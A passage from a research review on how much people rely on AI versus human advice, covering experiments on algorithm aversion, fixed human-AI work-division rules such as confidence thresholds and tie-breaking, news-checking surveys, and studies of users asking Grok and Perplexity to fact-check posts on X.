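The extra reliance on the algorithm for hard questions appeared three times, so it is probably real, but it is small. In the first experiment, difficulty also raised the weight people gave the crowd's advice by about 13 points, so it mainly made them more willing to take advice from either source. The extra reliance on the algorithm may also be reasonable. A person who struggles to count a large crowd can expect others to struggle too, while the photograph may not be especially hard for an algorithm.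 Bogert and colleagues acknowledge that earlier research found either no effect of difficulty or the opposite effect.

In the third experiment, half of the advice was twice the true number. Participants gave this bad advice about 11 points less weight when it came from the crowd and more than 14 points less when it came from the algorithm. The larger drop for the algorithm was not enough to make them prefer the crowd. As with the math scores, participants were making estimates, not classifications.

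### Aversion or appreciation

The older dispute about algorithms began with findings that seemed to conflict. In *Algorithm aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey reported that people avoid algorithms after seeing them make mistakes, even when the algorithms outperform humans. In 2019, Logg and colleagues found that people gave advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm. Sele and Chugunova report that in one of Logg and colleagues' experiments, 88% of participants chose an algorithm's advice over a person's.

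The more recent comparisons mostly side with Logg and colleagues, but only two of them involve classification.

| Study | Task | Classification? | Human advisor | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sele and Chugunova | predicting test ranks | no | one stranger | preferred the algorithm |
| Vodrahalli and colleagues, public | art, cities, sarcasm, income | yes | strangers | AI in three tasks, humans in one |
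| Vodrahalli and colleagues, dermatologists | whether to biopsy | yes | strangers | no clear difference |
| Kahn and colleagues | friendly or hostile aircraft | yes | analyst | no clear difference |
| Fu and Hanaki | share of human-written text | no | students or linguists | ChatGPT over students, about level with linguists |
| Bogert and colleagues | counting people | no | large crowd | relied more on the algorithm |

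Results are more mixed for classification tasks than for other tasks. This may be a coincidence, because the tasks differ in many other ways, but it is a reason not to assume that the strong appreciation found in estimation tasks will carry over to judging whether a review is fake.

The most obvious difference between the two older studies is whether people saw the algorithm fail. According to Sele and Chugunova, people in the work of Dietvorst and colleagues who received no feedback on the algorithm's performance either preferred it or were indifferent. People can therefore prefer an algorithm at first and become averse to it after seeing it make a mistake. Sele and Chugunova, Vodrahalli and colleagues, and Fu and Hanaki all withheld the right answers during the task, so they measured reliance in the conditions where people are most likely to favor the algorithm. Sele and Chugunova did tell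 people that the model was usually off by 15 to 20 percentiles, and most still preferred it, which suggests that knowing an algorithm makes errors isn't enough to cause aversion.

None of the newer experiments let people watch an AI and an equally good human make the same mistakes. The photograph experiment came closest, and the extra penalty for bad algorithmic advice in it was only about 3.5 points. But participants had to work out for themselves that the advice was bad, and being shown that an algorithm was wrong may have a stronger effect.

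The two older studies also differ in what people could choose instead of the algorithm. According to Sele and Chugunova, participants in the aversion study decided whether to use the algorithm, while the 88% in the appreciation study chose between an algorithm and another person. Overconfidence in one's own judgment can therefore look like aversion in the first study but not in the second, which could explain much of the apparent conflict.

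Chugunova and Sele hypothesized that people welcome algorithmic advice but resist handing over the decision, but their later experiment gave this only limited support. As they expected, people chose the algorithm more often when they could adjust its predictions, but two thirds of choices still went to the algorithm when people had to delegate completely. Who has the final say may change how strongly people prefer an algorithm to a person, but it didn't reverse the preference in that experiment.

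Who the human advisor is matters more. The Osaka students relied on linguists about as much as on ChatGPT, and far less on other students. Fu and Hanaki also cite a study by Larkin and colleagues (2022) in which people changed their decisions about medicine and finance more in response to a human expert than to an AI. People who rely more on an AI than on a stranger may therefore rely even more on a doctor or an experienced investigator. People also don't always prefer AI to strangers. Fu and Hanaki mention a 2025 study of numerical estimates by Zheng and colleagues that found no general tendency to rely more on AI than on peers.

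The kind of task matters too. Fu and Hanaki report that Castelo and colleagues (2019) found stronger aversion to algorithms in subjective tasks than in objective ones, and Bogert and colleagues cite evidence that people prefer human advice on how funny a joke will be. The results for sarcasm fit this pattern, even though the researchers had a right answer for every comment. People seem to respond to whether a task feels like one for a human. Moral decisions remain largely untested here. None of these experiments asked participants to make one, and in the study by Park and colleagues, people choosing advisors for moral dilemmas could choose only among AI systems.

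People could prefer either a human or an AI advisor for detecting fake reviews. Readers who see the task as judging whether a guest is sincere may prefer a human, as people did with sarcasm, while those who see it as looking for patterns in text may prefer an AI, as the students did with machine-written news.

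## Pooled data and tests of fixed rules for dividing the work

Most of the experiments so far let each person decide when to rely on an AI. A company that screens reviews could instead set a rule in advance, for example that the AI classifies every review on which its confidence is high and a person classifies the rest. Such a rule allows no exceptions, but it prevents people's overconfidence from affecting which reviews go to the AI. Whether it does better depends on how well people judge when to rely on the AI.

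### Combinations compared with the better partner

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled experiments on people and AI working together and compared each combination with whichever of the two did better alone. In decision tasks, where people chose from a fixed set of options, combinations scored 0.27 standard deviations lower (confidence interval 0.10 to 0.44). If scores in a task had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, that would be a loss of 2.7 points. In tasks where people created something, combinations scored 0.19 standard deviations higher, but this estimate rests on only 34 results and could be due to chance.

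The comparison is slightly biased against the combinations. When a person and an AI are about equally good, luck partly decides which of them scores higher in a given experiment, and that luck inflates the higher score. The true loss in decision tasks may therefore be somewhat smaller than 0.27.

A later meta-analysis, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), adds new studies automatically as they appear. Its studies are more recent and almost none were in the earlier analysis, but it found the same pattern. AI improved people's performance, but combinations of people and AI didn't outperform the better partner. Combinations did better when people and AI handled different parts of the task. This is mildly encouraging for fixed rules, but the experiments that divided the work may have used tasks that were easier to divide, and the evidence that such combinations come closer to beating the better partner is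 not very strong (*p* = 0.031, with several such comparisons).

### Finding a rule from people's accuracy

In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (2025, revised August 2026), Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky developed a five-step method for finding the best rule in two-category tasks. Their example is checking whether statements are true or false.

1. Calibrate the AI, so that its probabilities match reality. Of the statements it rates 80% likely to be true, 80% should be true.
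2. Show people these probabilities along with the statements, and measure how often people are right at each level.
3. Work out how often the AI is right at each level. If it gives a probability of *x*, its best guess is right with a probability of *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is larger.
4. Let the AI decide at the levels where it is more accurate than people who see its prediction, and send the other cases to a person.
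5. Decide how much of the AI's prediction to show that person.

The table shows some of the estimates from their experiment.

| AI's probability that the statement is true | Accuracy of people who see it | Accuracy of the AI | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24% | 73% | 76% | AI |
| 50% | 62% | 50% | person |
| 57% | 64% | 57% | person |
| 81% | 79% | 81% | AI |

When the AI gave a probability below 33% or above 69%, it was more accurate than people who saw its prediction. People did better between those values because they could look things up and the AI was close to guessing.

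For the fifth step, suppose a person has to decide every case, and the AI gives half of the statements a probability of 24% and the other half 81%. People who see these figures will be right about 76% of the time on average, compared with about 63% for people who know only the average probability, 52.5%. Showing the figures helps much less if the AI has already decided the cases it is confident about, because the remaining probabilities are all fairly close to 50%.

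This calculation assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on how it is worded or which other cases they receive. The assumption allows Agarwal and colleagues to predict how well a rule will work before anyone tries it.

### A test with 3,501 fact-checkers

Agarwal and colleagues recruited American adults through Prolific. The statements came from Wikipedia, and 65.4% of them were true. GPT-4o, a leading OpenAI model at the time, supplied the probabilities without internet access. Participants could search the web, and each statement came with a link to a Google search. Participants earned 35 cents for each correct answer, plus a chance to win $20 that depended on the accuracy of their own stated probabilities. They learned the right answer after every statement.

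In July 2024, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements and always saw the AI's probability. They were right 73.5% of the time, and the AI alone would have been right 73.3% of the time. People did better than the AI on the uncertain statements and worse on the others, and these differences nearly cancelled out.

In September 2024, another 2,000 people each judged 40 statements, eight under each of five arrangements. The table also includes results for the AI alone, for comparison. Statements that the AI settled count as taking no time.

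| Arrangement | Predicted accuracy | Measured accuracy | Person's time per statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| People decide everything without the AI | 67.3% | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 73.5% | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People decide everything and see one of three probability levels | 73.2% | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest without it | 74.8% | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
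| AI decides when confident, people decide the rest and see its probability | 75.1% | 74.9% | 20 seconds |
| AI decides everything | 73.3% | not tested | none |

The best rule was 2.6 percentage points more accurate than letting people decide every case while seeing the AI's probability, and 1.6 points more accurate than the AI alone. Both differences were statistically significant. Showing people the AI's probability on the cases left to them added only 0.2 points, which could be due to chance. It helped more when people had to decide every case, adding about 3.5 points, and showing the probability as one of three rough levels worked as well as giving the exact figure.

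The rule saved a lot of time compared with having people check everything, but people added little to the accuracy of the AI alone. For every thousand statements, people who judged only the uncertain ones, without seeing the AI's probability, spent about four and a half hours to add 14 correct answers. People who judged all thousand and saw the AI's probability spent more than 12 hours and were about a percentage point less accurate than the AI.

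The predictions were all within 1.6 points of the results. The largest error was for people without the AI, who did better than predicted, probably because the statements that were easy for the AI were also a little easier for people. This contradicts the method's main assumption, but the effect was too small to change which arrangements worked best.

Participants saw the AI's probability before they answered and could never hand over a statement without seeing it. The experiment therefore compares a fixed rule with advice, not with voluntary delegation. Fügener and colleagues compared a fixed rule with voluntary delegation in their image experiments. There too, an AI that passed its uncertain cases to people did much better than people who chose what to delegate.

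A rule like this also needs many cases with known answers, first to calibrate the AI and then to measure people's accuracy. A fact-checking organization may have them, but a site that wants to catch fake reviews usually doesn't.

### Overconfidence, distrust and reduced effort

People who saw the AI's probability would have done better if they had followed the AI whenever it was confident. They may have trusted their own reading of the evidence too much, trusted the AI too little, or worked less carefully after seeing its prediction.

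To separate these explanations, Agarwal and colleagues first measured how informative people's own readings were, using statements judged without the AI. They then took the answers people gave after seeing a particular AI probability, and assumed that people whose own reading favored "true" more strongly also gave higher final answers. They matched the two sets of answers from lowest to highest to infer how much weight people gave to their own reading and to the AI.

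A simple version of this model raises the odds implied by each source to a power and multiplies the results. If the sources are independent and half of the statements are true, both powers should be 1. The estimated powers were 1.6 for participants' own reading and 0.8 for the AI.

Suppose someone judges from her own reading that a statement is 70% likely to be true, and the AI gives a probability of 25%. The right combined odds are 7/3 × 1/3 = 0.78, or a probability of 44%, so she should answer "false". With the participants' weights, the odds are (7/3)^1.6 × (1/3)^0.8 = 1.61, or a probability of 62%, so she answers "true".

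According to the full model, participants would have been 2.2 percentage points more accurate if they had weighed both sources perfectly. Correcting only their overconfidence would have added 1.7 points, and correcting only their distrust of the AI 0.1. An accuracy label addresses distrust, so it would probably have helped these participants little. Their stated probabilities were also overconfident. Of the statements they called certainly true, 16% were false, and of those they called certainly false, 29% were true.

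Reduced effort mattered less. People spent about seven seconds less on a statement when they could see that the AI rated it very likely to be true, and about four seconds less when the AI rated it very likely to be false. But the estimated accuracy of their own readings fell by only 0.1 points overall, and by 2.7 points on the rare statements that the AI rated less than 25% likely to be true.

These estimates depend on the assumptions that everyone weighs the evidence in the same way and that time, clicks and reported use of outside sources capture all differences in effort. The researchers also hadn't preregistered this part of the analysis. The result fits the overconfidence that Bhattacharya and colleagues found with the game-show transcripts, but it may not apply to experts. Agarwal and colleagues cite an earlier study of radiologists in which the corresponding powers were 0.87 for the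 radiologist's own reading and 0.26 for the AI, so distrust of the AI was the main problem. They suggest that professionals know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs overrate themselves and are more open to advice.

If people react too weakly to an AI's confidence, one response is to exaggerate it. Agarwal and colleagues calculate that this would produce 74.7% accuracy if people took the exaggerated figures at face value. Once people learned what the figures meant, accuracy would fall to 73.3%, slightly below the 73.5% predicted for honest figures.

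### The same rule with a newer AI

Agarwal and colleagues also used their estimates of people's accuracy to predict how the rule would work with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading OpenAI model in mid-2026. With web access, the model classified 86.4% of the statements correctly. The best rule would send 13.9% of statements to people, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, and would raise accuracy only to 86.7%. Showing people the model's probability and letting them decide every statement would lower accuracy to 83.0%.

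Even that small gain from people may be an overestimate. The prediction assumes that people would do as well on the statements the new model is uncertain about as they did on those GPT-4o was uncertain about in 2024. But statements that remain uncertain after a good web search are probably harder for people too.

The model's accuracy is also uncertain because some of the answers in the dataset are wrong. The researchers checked 20 statements on which the model disagreed with the dataset and found that the dataset's answer was wrong or ambiguous for 12. If that share is typical, the model's real error rate is closer to 5% than to 14%.

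### A second person as tie-breaker

In *The hybrid confirmation tree*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) tested a rule that needs no confidence scores. A person and an AI classify each case independently. If they agree, their answer is final; otherwise, a second person decides. At least one person therefore supports every final decision, which may matter where laws or professional standards require human responsibility.

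Suppose each person is right about 70% of reviews and the AI is right about 80%. Suppose also that they make their mistakes independently, so a review that fools one of them is no more likely to fool another. The final answer is right in three situations:

- The first person and the AI are both right: 0.7 × 0.8 = 56%.
- The first person is right, the AI is wrong and the second person is right: 0.7 × 0.2 × 0.7 = 9.8%.
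- The first person is wrong, the AI is right and the second person is right: 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 16.8%.

The method is right 82.6% of the time, which is better than either the person or the AI alone. The first person and the AI disagree on 38% of the reviews, and those reviews need a second human reading, so the method takes an average of 1.38 human readings per review. A majority vote among three people, with the third called in only to break ties, would be right 78.4% of the time and take an average of 2.42 readings per review.

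The method overrules the AI only when both people disagree with it. If mistakes are independent, the method is more accurate than the AI only if two people who agree are right more often than the AI is. Two people who are each right 70% of the time are right in about 84% of the cases where they agree (0.49 / (0.49 + 0.09)), so they can improve on an AI that is right 80% of the time. If each person were right only 60% of the time, they would be right in 69% of the cases where they agree, and the method would lower accuracy from the AI's 80% to 74.4%.

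Tie-breaking also gives some protection against a bad AI. If the AI were one of the lemons from the market experiment, with an accuracy of only 15%, two people who are each right 70% of the time would still reach 55% by using it only to break ties, compared with 15% for someone who delegated everything to it.

In practice, people tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weaker evidence than calculated. Berger and colleagues applied the method to six existing datasets on skin cancer, deepfake videos, forecasting and whether offenders would be rearrested. The method was 2.3 to 10.4 percentage points more accurate than a majority vote among three people and needed 28% to 44% fewer human judgments, but it was less accurate than the AI alone on all six datasets.

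### Tie-breaking compared with advice

In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger and colleagues compared tie-breaking with ordinary AI advice on the ten datasets described at the start, which contain over 41,000 human decisions. Tie-breaking was more accurate in every dataset, by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points, though in four of them the margin of error included zero.

The pooled advantage was 4.45 points. This figure weights every case equally, and more than half of the cases come from the repeat-arrest data, where the advantage was 5.8 points. The simple average across the ten datasets was 3.4 points.

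The difference arises when the person and the AI disagree, which happened in about 34 of every 100 cases. The AI was right in 21 of these and the person in 13. When the AI was right, people who saw its advice adopted it 34% of the time, while an independent second person sided with it 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong, people kept their own correct answer 80% of the time, while the second person agreed with that answer 47% of the time. The table shows how many of the 34 disagreements each approach would settle correctly at these rates.

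| How to settle the disagreement | AI was right (21 cases) | AI was wrong (13 cases) | Total correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person always keeps her own answer | 0 | 13 | 13 |
| Person decides after seeing the AI's advice | 7.1 | 10.4 | 17.5 |
| Second person decides | 14.9 | 6.1 | 21.0 |
| AI always decides | 21 | 0 | 21 |

On average, the second person did no better than always following the AI would have. The second person sided with the AI 71% of the time when it was right and 53% of the time when it was wrong. That gap of 18 percentage points was 14 for people who saw the AI's advice, so the second person was only slightly better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. Most of the benefit of tie-breaking came from siding with the AI more often.

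However, always following the AI would be a bad rule for some of these tasks. The AI used for political headlines, ChatGPT 3.5, was only 52% accurate. The researchers counted unsure answers as wrong, and 65% of its answers on true headlines were unsure.

### Deceptive reviews

The deception data come from Lai and Tan's hotel-review experiment. The differences Berger and colleagues report imply that tie-breaking would be right about 68.6% of the time.

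| Approach | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People alone | 51.1% |
| People who see the classifier's verdict | 61.9% |
| Tie-breaking | about 68.6% |
| People who see the verdict and its stated accuracy | 74.6% |
| Classifier alone | 87% |

Tie-breaking improved on plain advice by more here than in any other dataset, but it did worse than advice with a sentence about the classifier's accuracy. Adding that sentence helped more than adding a second reader because two readers who are barely better than chance are right only about 52% of the time when they agree, so they contribute little when they overrule the classifier.

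This was one of 16 comparisons between tie-breaking and advice that came with extra information, usually an explanation of the AI's verdict. Berger and colleagues report that tie-breaking was more accurate in 11 of them. Seven of those 11 results are weak evidence that tie-breaking is better than advice. In three, people saw highlighted words or example reviews but never the AI's verdict, so they had no advice to follow. In the other four, the estimated probability that the advantage exceeded one percentage point was only 51% to 55%.

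### The cost of the second person

Across the ten datasets, between 20% and 49% of cases needed a second person. Hotel reviews needed one most often, because readers who are close to guessing disagree with any classifier about half the time. For every thousand reviews, the method would take about 490 extra readings and produce about 66 more correct labels than plain advice. Stating the classifier's accuracy would produce about 127 more and take no extra readings.

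The comparison with advice is also uneven because only one side gets a second person's opinion. A fairer test would give people who see the AI's advice a second opinion in the same number of cases. Berger and colleagues did not run that test.

An organization can limit the cost by reserving its best people for disputed cases. Among people who judged cases both with and without advice, someone in the least accurate third scored 17 points higher than with ordinary advice when the tie-breaker came from the most accurate third, but about one point lower when the tie-breaker came from the least accurate third. These estimates probably exaggerate the value of a good tie-breaker, because the researchers used the same unaided answers to rank people and to break ties. Lucky guesses that raised someone's rank also made them look more accurate as a tie-breaker.

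The extra readings can also give a designer control over which kind of mistake is more common. Berger and colleagues point out that the designer can choose how readily the AI labels a review fake. If the AI labels every review genuine, a review counts as fake only when both people say so, whereas if it labels every review fake, one person's judgment is enough to count a review as fake. With settings in between, a site that worries about false accusations can accuse fewer honest reviewers by accepting more missed fakes.

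### The limits of old data

Nobody in these datasets worked under the tie-breaking rule. The researchers simulated it by taking one person's unaided answer as the first judgment and another person's as the tie-breaker. A real tie-breaker would know that every case she sees is disputed, so she might read more carefully or try to guess which answer came from the AI. The first person might also work less carefully, knowing that the AI and a colleague could catch her mistakes.

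Some of the figures on how people respond to advice are also indirect. Where different people had worked with and without advice, the researchers inferred the switch rate for each case by comparing the two groups. They set the rate to zero if the advised group had moved away from the AI's answer, or if it seemed to have moved further toward that answer than was possible. With only five unaided answers per hotel review, both will sometimes happen by chance. Replacing rates that were too high to be possible with zero makes people look less willing to follow advice than they were. This affects the 34% and 80% rates, but not the comparison of final accuracy.

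Old datasets were also collected with old AI systems, and what the second person can add depends on how accurate the AI is. In the worked example, when two people both disagree with an AI that is right 80% of the time, they are right in 58% of those cases. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the same two people are right in only 22%.

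## Surveys and records of use outside the laboratory

Experimenters decide which cases people see and which AI can advise them. In everyday life, someone who comes across a doubtful claim can ignore it, judge it alone or ask almost anyone, including an AI chatbot. In surveys, people say where they would turn, and public posts on X (formerly Twitter) show some people asking about such claims. Nearly all of this evidence concerns news and politics rather than reviews or skin moles.

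### Where people say they would check doubtful news

For the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2025* (2025), researchers surveyed 97,055 people in 48 countries and territories. They asked them to imagine finding something important in online news that they suspected was false, misleading or fake, and then asked, "If you decided you wanted to check it, where would you usually go?" Respondents could choose any number of answers from a list.

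| Where they would go | All | Aged 18–34 | Aged 35 and over |
|---|---|---|---|
| A news source they trust | 38% | 36% | 39% |
| An official source, such as a government website | 35% | 37% | 34% |
| A search engine | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| A fact-checking website | 25% | 24% | 25% |
| Somebody they know and trust | 19% | 19% | 20% |
| Comments from other users | 18% | 22% | 17% |
| Wikipedia | 17% | 18% | 17% |
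| A social media or video network | 14% | 21% | 12% |
| An AI chatbot | 9% | 13% | 7% |

The remaining 13% didn't know where they would go. The shares for all ages add up to 208%, so people who had an answer chose about 2.4 options on average. Few of the 9% who named a chatbot are therefore likely to rely on it alone. Younger people were nearly twice as likely as older people to name a chatbot, but about equally likely to name official sources, search engines and fact-checkers, so for many younger people a chatbot seems to be an extra place to check.

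Chatbots were named by 9% of people with little formal education and 10% of those with a lot. The gap was much larger for trusted news sources, at 29% and 46%. People with less education had fewer other sources in mind, but they weren't keener on AI.

The list makes it hard to compare chatbots with human advisors, because two options were "a news source I trust" and "somebody I know and trust personally", while the chatbot option didn't mention trust. Comments from other users are more like the anonymous advisors in many experiments, and twice as many people named comments as named a chatbot. In the laboratory, people mostly relied on AI at least as much as on strangers. Both results can be true, because comments already appear under a post and take almost no effort to read.

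The share of people who end up with an AI's answer may also be higher than 9%, because a third of respondents would use a search engine, and search engines now often put an AI-written summary above the results. The researchers surveyed about 2,000 people in each country, so these figures describe an average country rather than the world's population.

Chatbots have since become a more common source of news. According to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), 10% of people use one for news each week, up from 7% a year earlier. The share is 5% in the oldest age group and 17% in the youngest. A third of these users, or about 3% of everyone surveyed, ask chatbots to assess how reliable a news source is. This use ranks high in places with little press freedom, such as Hong Kong and Turkey, and in places with low trust in news, such as Hungary and Romania. People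 there may turn to AI because they doubt the human alternatives. But assessing a source is different from checking a claim, so the figure doesn't show whether the 9% has grown.

Among chatbot users, 44% trust news from AI chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users. This fits the experiments in which people who expected more of an AI relied on it more, although using a chatbot may also make people trust it.

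Some users check the answers they get. In 27 countries, 4% of all respondents said they always or often clicked through from a chatbot to the original news source, compared with 19% for search engines. The Decoder, a technology news site, argues that people could verify AI answers but don't, though it notes that few people use chatbots for news. Only 9% of respondents did, so the 4% amounts to roughly four in ten of those who use chatbots for news. Of those who click through, 44% said they do so to verify facts. These figures are self-reported, and the Reuters Institute warns that many people may overestimate how often and how thoroughly they check things.

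### Asking a chatbot on X

On X, a user can tag an AI chatbot in a reply to a post and ask whether the post is true, and the chatbot answers publicly. *@Grok Is This True?* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2026) reports 1,671,841 such requests in English between February and September 2025, sent to Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, and Perplexity, an AI search tool. They made up 7.6% of all interactions with the two. The news site Indicator reports that "@grok is this true?" was the most common message to Grok in its first six months on X. The researchers' later counts differ somewhat, and a September 2026 version gives 1,555,275 requests.

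Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, found a larger share. They used a language model to classify 169,137 exchanges with Grok from March to May 2025, and it labeled 17.8% as requests for verification. The gap may come from different definitions, languages and dates. Fewer than half of the prompts in their sample were in English, so an English-only count misses many requests.

People were still asking Grok to check claims in early 2026. Wack and Warren (2026), in *Fact-check?*, collected a random tenth of the replies to Grok in January and February that contained phrases such as "is this true". Their sample of 47,899 queries implies a total of about 480,000 over the two months, or around 8,000 a day. Not all were sincere, since users also tag Grok to mock whoever wrote the post. Wack and Warren sorted the queries with a language model, which labeled 24.4% as rhetorical or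 as containing no question. Renault and colleagues had excluded only about 5% of answers as humorous, so researchers don't agree on how many requests are sincere.

People who asked Grok were much more likely to be Republicans than Democrats, while the opposite was true of Perplexity. Supporters of both parties asked more often about posts by Republicans. This could reflect which posts they saw as well as greater suspicion of posts by Republicans.

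It's less clear how many people ask regularly. Bobek and colleagues report that 76.8% of users prompted Grok only once and conclude that use is widespread but shallow. However, they counted prompts within a sample, and a frequent user can easily appear in it only once. If the sample included one prompt in fifty at random, about nine in ten of the sampled users who had prompted Grok ten times would appear only once. The true share of one-time users must therefore be lower than 76.8%, perhaps much lower.

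Renault and colleagues found that most requests concerned politics, economics and current events. Wack and Warren sorted posts by keywords and placed about 15% under war and geopolitics, 15% under politics and government, 8% under the economy, and 2.5% under health. They couldn't assign a topic to 41% of the posts with this method. Nearly 90% of the queries Grok answered were about whether a stated fact was true, about 5% concerned quotations, and about 5% concerned whether an image or video was real.

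### How many of the questioned posts are true

Grok gave a clear verdict on 19,042 of the posts that Wack and Warren studied, and rated 51.4% of those true. With mixed answers and refusals included, it rated 40.0% true and 37.9% false. Most deception experiments use equal numbers of true and false cases, which may be fairly representative of the cases on which people ask for advice, though not of everything they read.

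The real share of true posts depends on how often Grok misjudged true posts and how often it misjudged false ones. If it misjudged 20% of each, the real share would be 52.3%, almost the same as the share it reported. If it misjudged 10% of the true posts and 30% of the false ones, the real share would be about 36%.

Wack and Warren conclude that people doubt accurate posts about as often as inaccurate ones. I think this is too strong, because people can ask whether a post is true without doubting it. Someone who asks may suspect it's false, hope for confirmation or have no opinion yet.

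### Agreement between chatbots and with fact-checkers

In *@Grok Is This True?*, the two chatbots agreed 52.6% of the time when both rated the same post. In 13.6% of cases, one rated the post true and the other rated it false. In the remaining third, they differed less sharply, for instance because only one gave a clear verdict.

Wack and Warren found much higher agreement when they asked Perplexity about a sample of posts that Grok had already rated. Perplexity agreed with 84.2% of Grok's "true" verdicts and 79.8% of its "false" ones. These figures exclude Grok's mixed answers and the posts that Perplexity couldn't resolve. The two studies may not conflict, because a similar restriction would bring the earlier figures close to these. If nearly all the agreements in the first study were on "true" or "false", the chatbots agreed in about 79% of the cases where both gave a clear verdict (52.6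 / (52.6 + 13.6)).

Renault and colleagues also had human fact-checkers rate 100 posts. Grok's public answers matched a fact-checker's rating 54.5% of the time and Perplexity's 57.7%, while the fact-checkers matched each other 64.0% of the time. In the later version, with 188 posts, the model Grok-3 matched a fact-checker's rating 57.9% of the time, and the fact-checkers matched each other 59.3% of the time. The higher figure for Grok doesn't necessarily show an improvement, since the earlier version found that Grok did better when researchers queried it directly than in its public replies on X.

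These percentages measure agreement, not accuracy. When two fact-checkers rate a post differently, at least one is wrong. If they agree only 59.3% of the time, the average fact-checker is wrong on at least 20% of posts, so even a perfect AI would match them at most 80% of the time. Grok's performance was not far from that of professionals in this comparison, but the professionals often disagreed about these posts.

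A chatbot can also do badly on some kinds of posts without its average accuracy showing it. The Digital Forensic Research Lab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes inaccurate and conflicting answers that Grok gave about posts on the fighting in June 2025. One example involved an AI-generated video of a destroyed airport, which had over 6.8 million views. Someone who knew only Grok's general record would have had little warning of these errors, as with the 20% advisor in the game-show experiment.

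Only 30.4% of the answers that Wack and Warren studied gave a link or named a source. Another 59.8% mentioned unnamed reports or searches, and the rest offered no evidence. To check an answer without a link or named source, users have to search for the evidence themselves. According to the theory of checking, this makes it more tempting to accept or ignore the answer without checking it.

### Whether the answers change minds

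Records from X show the question and the answer but not what the user believed afterwards. Wack and Warren say they didn't observe whether users accepted the answers or changed their beliefs. Researchers have had to return to experiments to study these effects.

Renault and colleagues showed chatbot fact-checks to Americans in a survey experiment with 1,592 participants. The fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, by about as much as professional fact-checks had in other studies. When participants knew that a fact-check came from Grok, their response depended on their party. Naming Perplexity had no such effect. Vodrahalli and colleagues also found that labels mattered, but their labels attributed identical advice to AI or to people rather than to specific brands.

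*On the Effectiveness of Fact Checking Information from Politically Congruent* (2026) found that chatbots lowered trust in false headlines equally well whether or not they seemed to share the reader's politics. Wrong or inconclusive fact-checks from the chatbots also changed trust in the news. *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2024) tested a language model that correctly identified most false political headlines, and found that its fact-checks could still leave readers worse at telling true headlines from false ones.

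These findings fit the lie-detection experiments, in which people followed bad advice as well as good. If asking for an answer makes people more willing to accept it, the findings may understate the effect on X. The experiment on weekend plans did not settle whether it does, and nobody has tested this with the users who tag Grok.

### What would be needed to measure reliance

These records don't contain enough information to calculate reliance. A delegation rate requires the number of posts a user judged without help, but the records include only the posts she asked about. They also lack her first and final answers, which are needed to calculate a switch rate. Even a user who thanks Grok may have held the same view before she asked.

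Only a minority of survey respondents said they would consult a chatbot, just as only a minority of judges in the experiment on weekend plans asked for a lie detector's verdict. But the judges had to pay for the verdict, while the survey respondents imagined a news story and chose from a list of mostly free alternatives. The same reluctance may not explain both low shares.

It is also hard to tell whether a user chose AI over a human advisor, because often no human verdict was available on the page. On X, volunteers write Community Notes on posts, and other volunteers rate the notes. Of the 29,294 posts in Wack and Warren's main analysis, 968 had a visible note when the researchers collected their data, and only 55 of those had one before anyone in the sample asked Grok. The typical visible note appeared 7.3 hours after the first question, while Grok usually answered within about a minute.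 X also doesn't display notes that confirm a post, so a user who doubted a true post couldn't have it confirmed this way. That user could still have searched for a professional fact-check or asked a friend, but the records would not show it.

There is some evidence that AI answers are replacing the volunteers' work. Indicator describes a study by Zhou and Hou that projected earlier trends in Community Notes past Grok's arrival on X in March 2025. The numbers of note requests, contributors, notes written and ratings all fell below the projection over the next three months. People may have shifted from human advisors to an AI one, but anything else that changed on X that spring could have contributed. After accounting for posts' popularity and other features, Bobek and colleagues found that posts with more questions to Grok were neither more nor less likely to get a helpful note. However, volunteers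 could be leaving the whole system without avoiding the particular posts that people ask Grok about.
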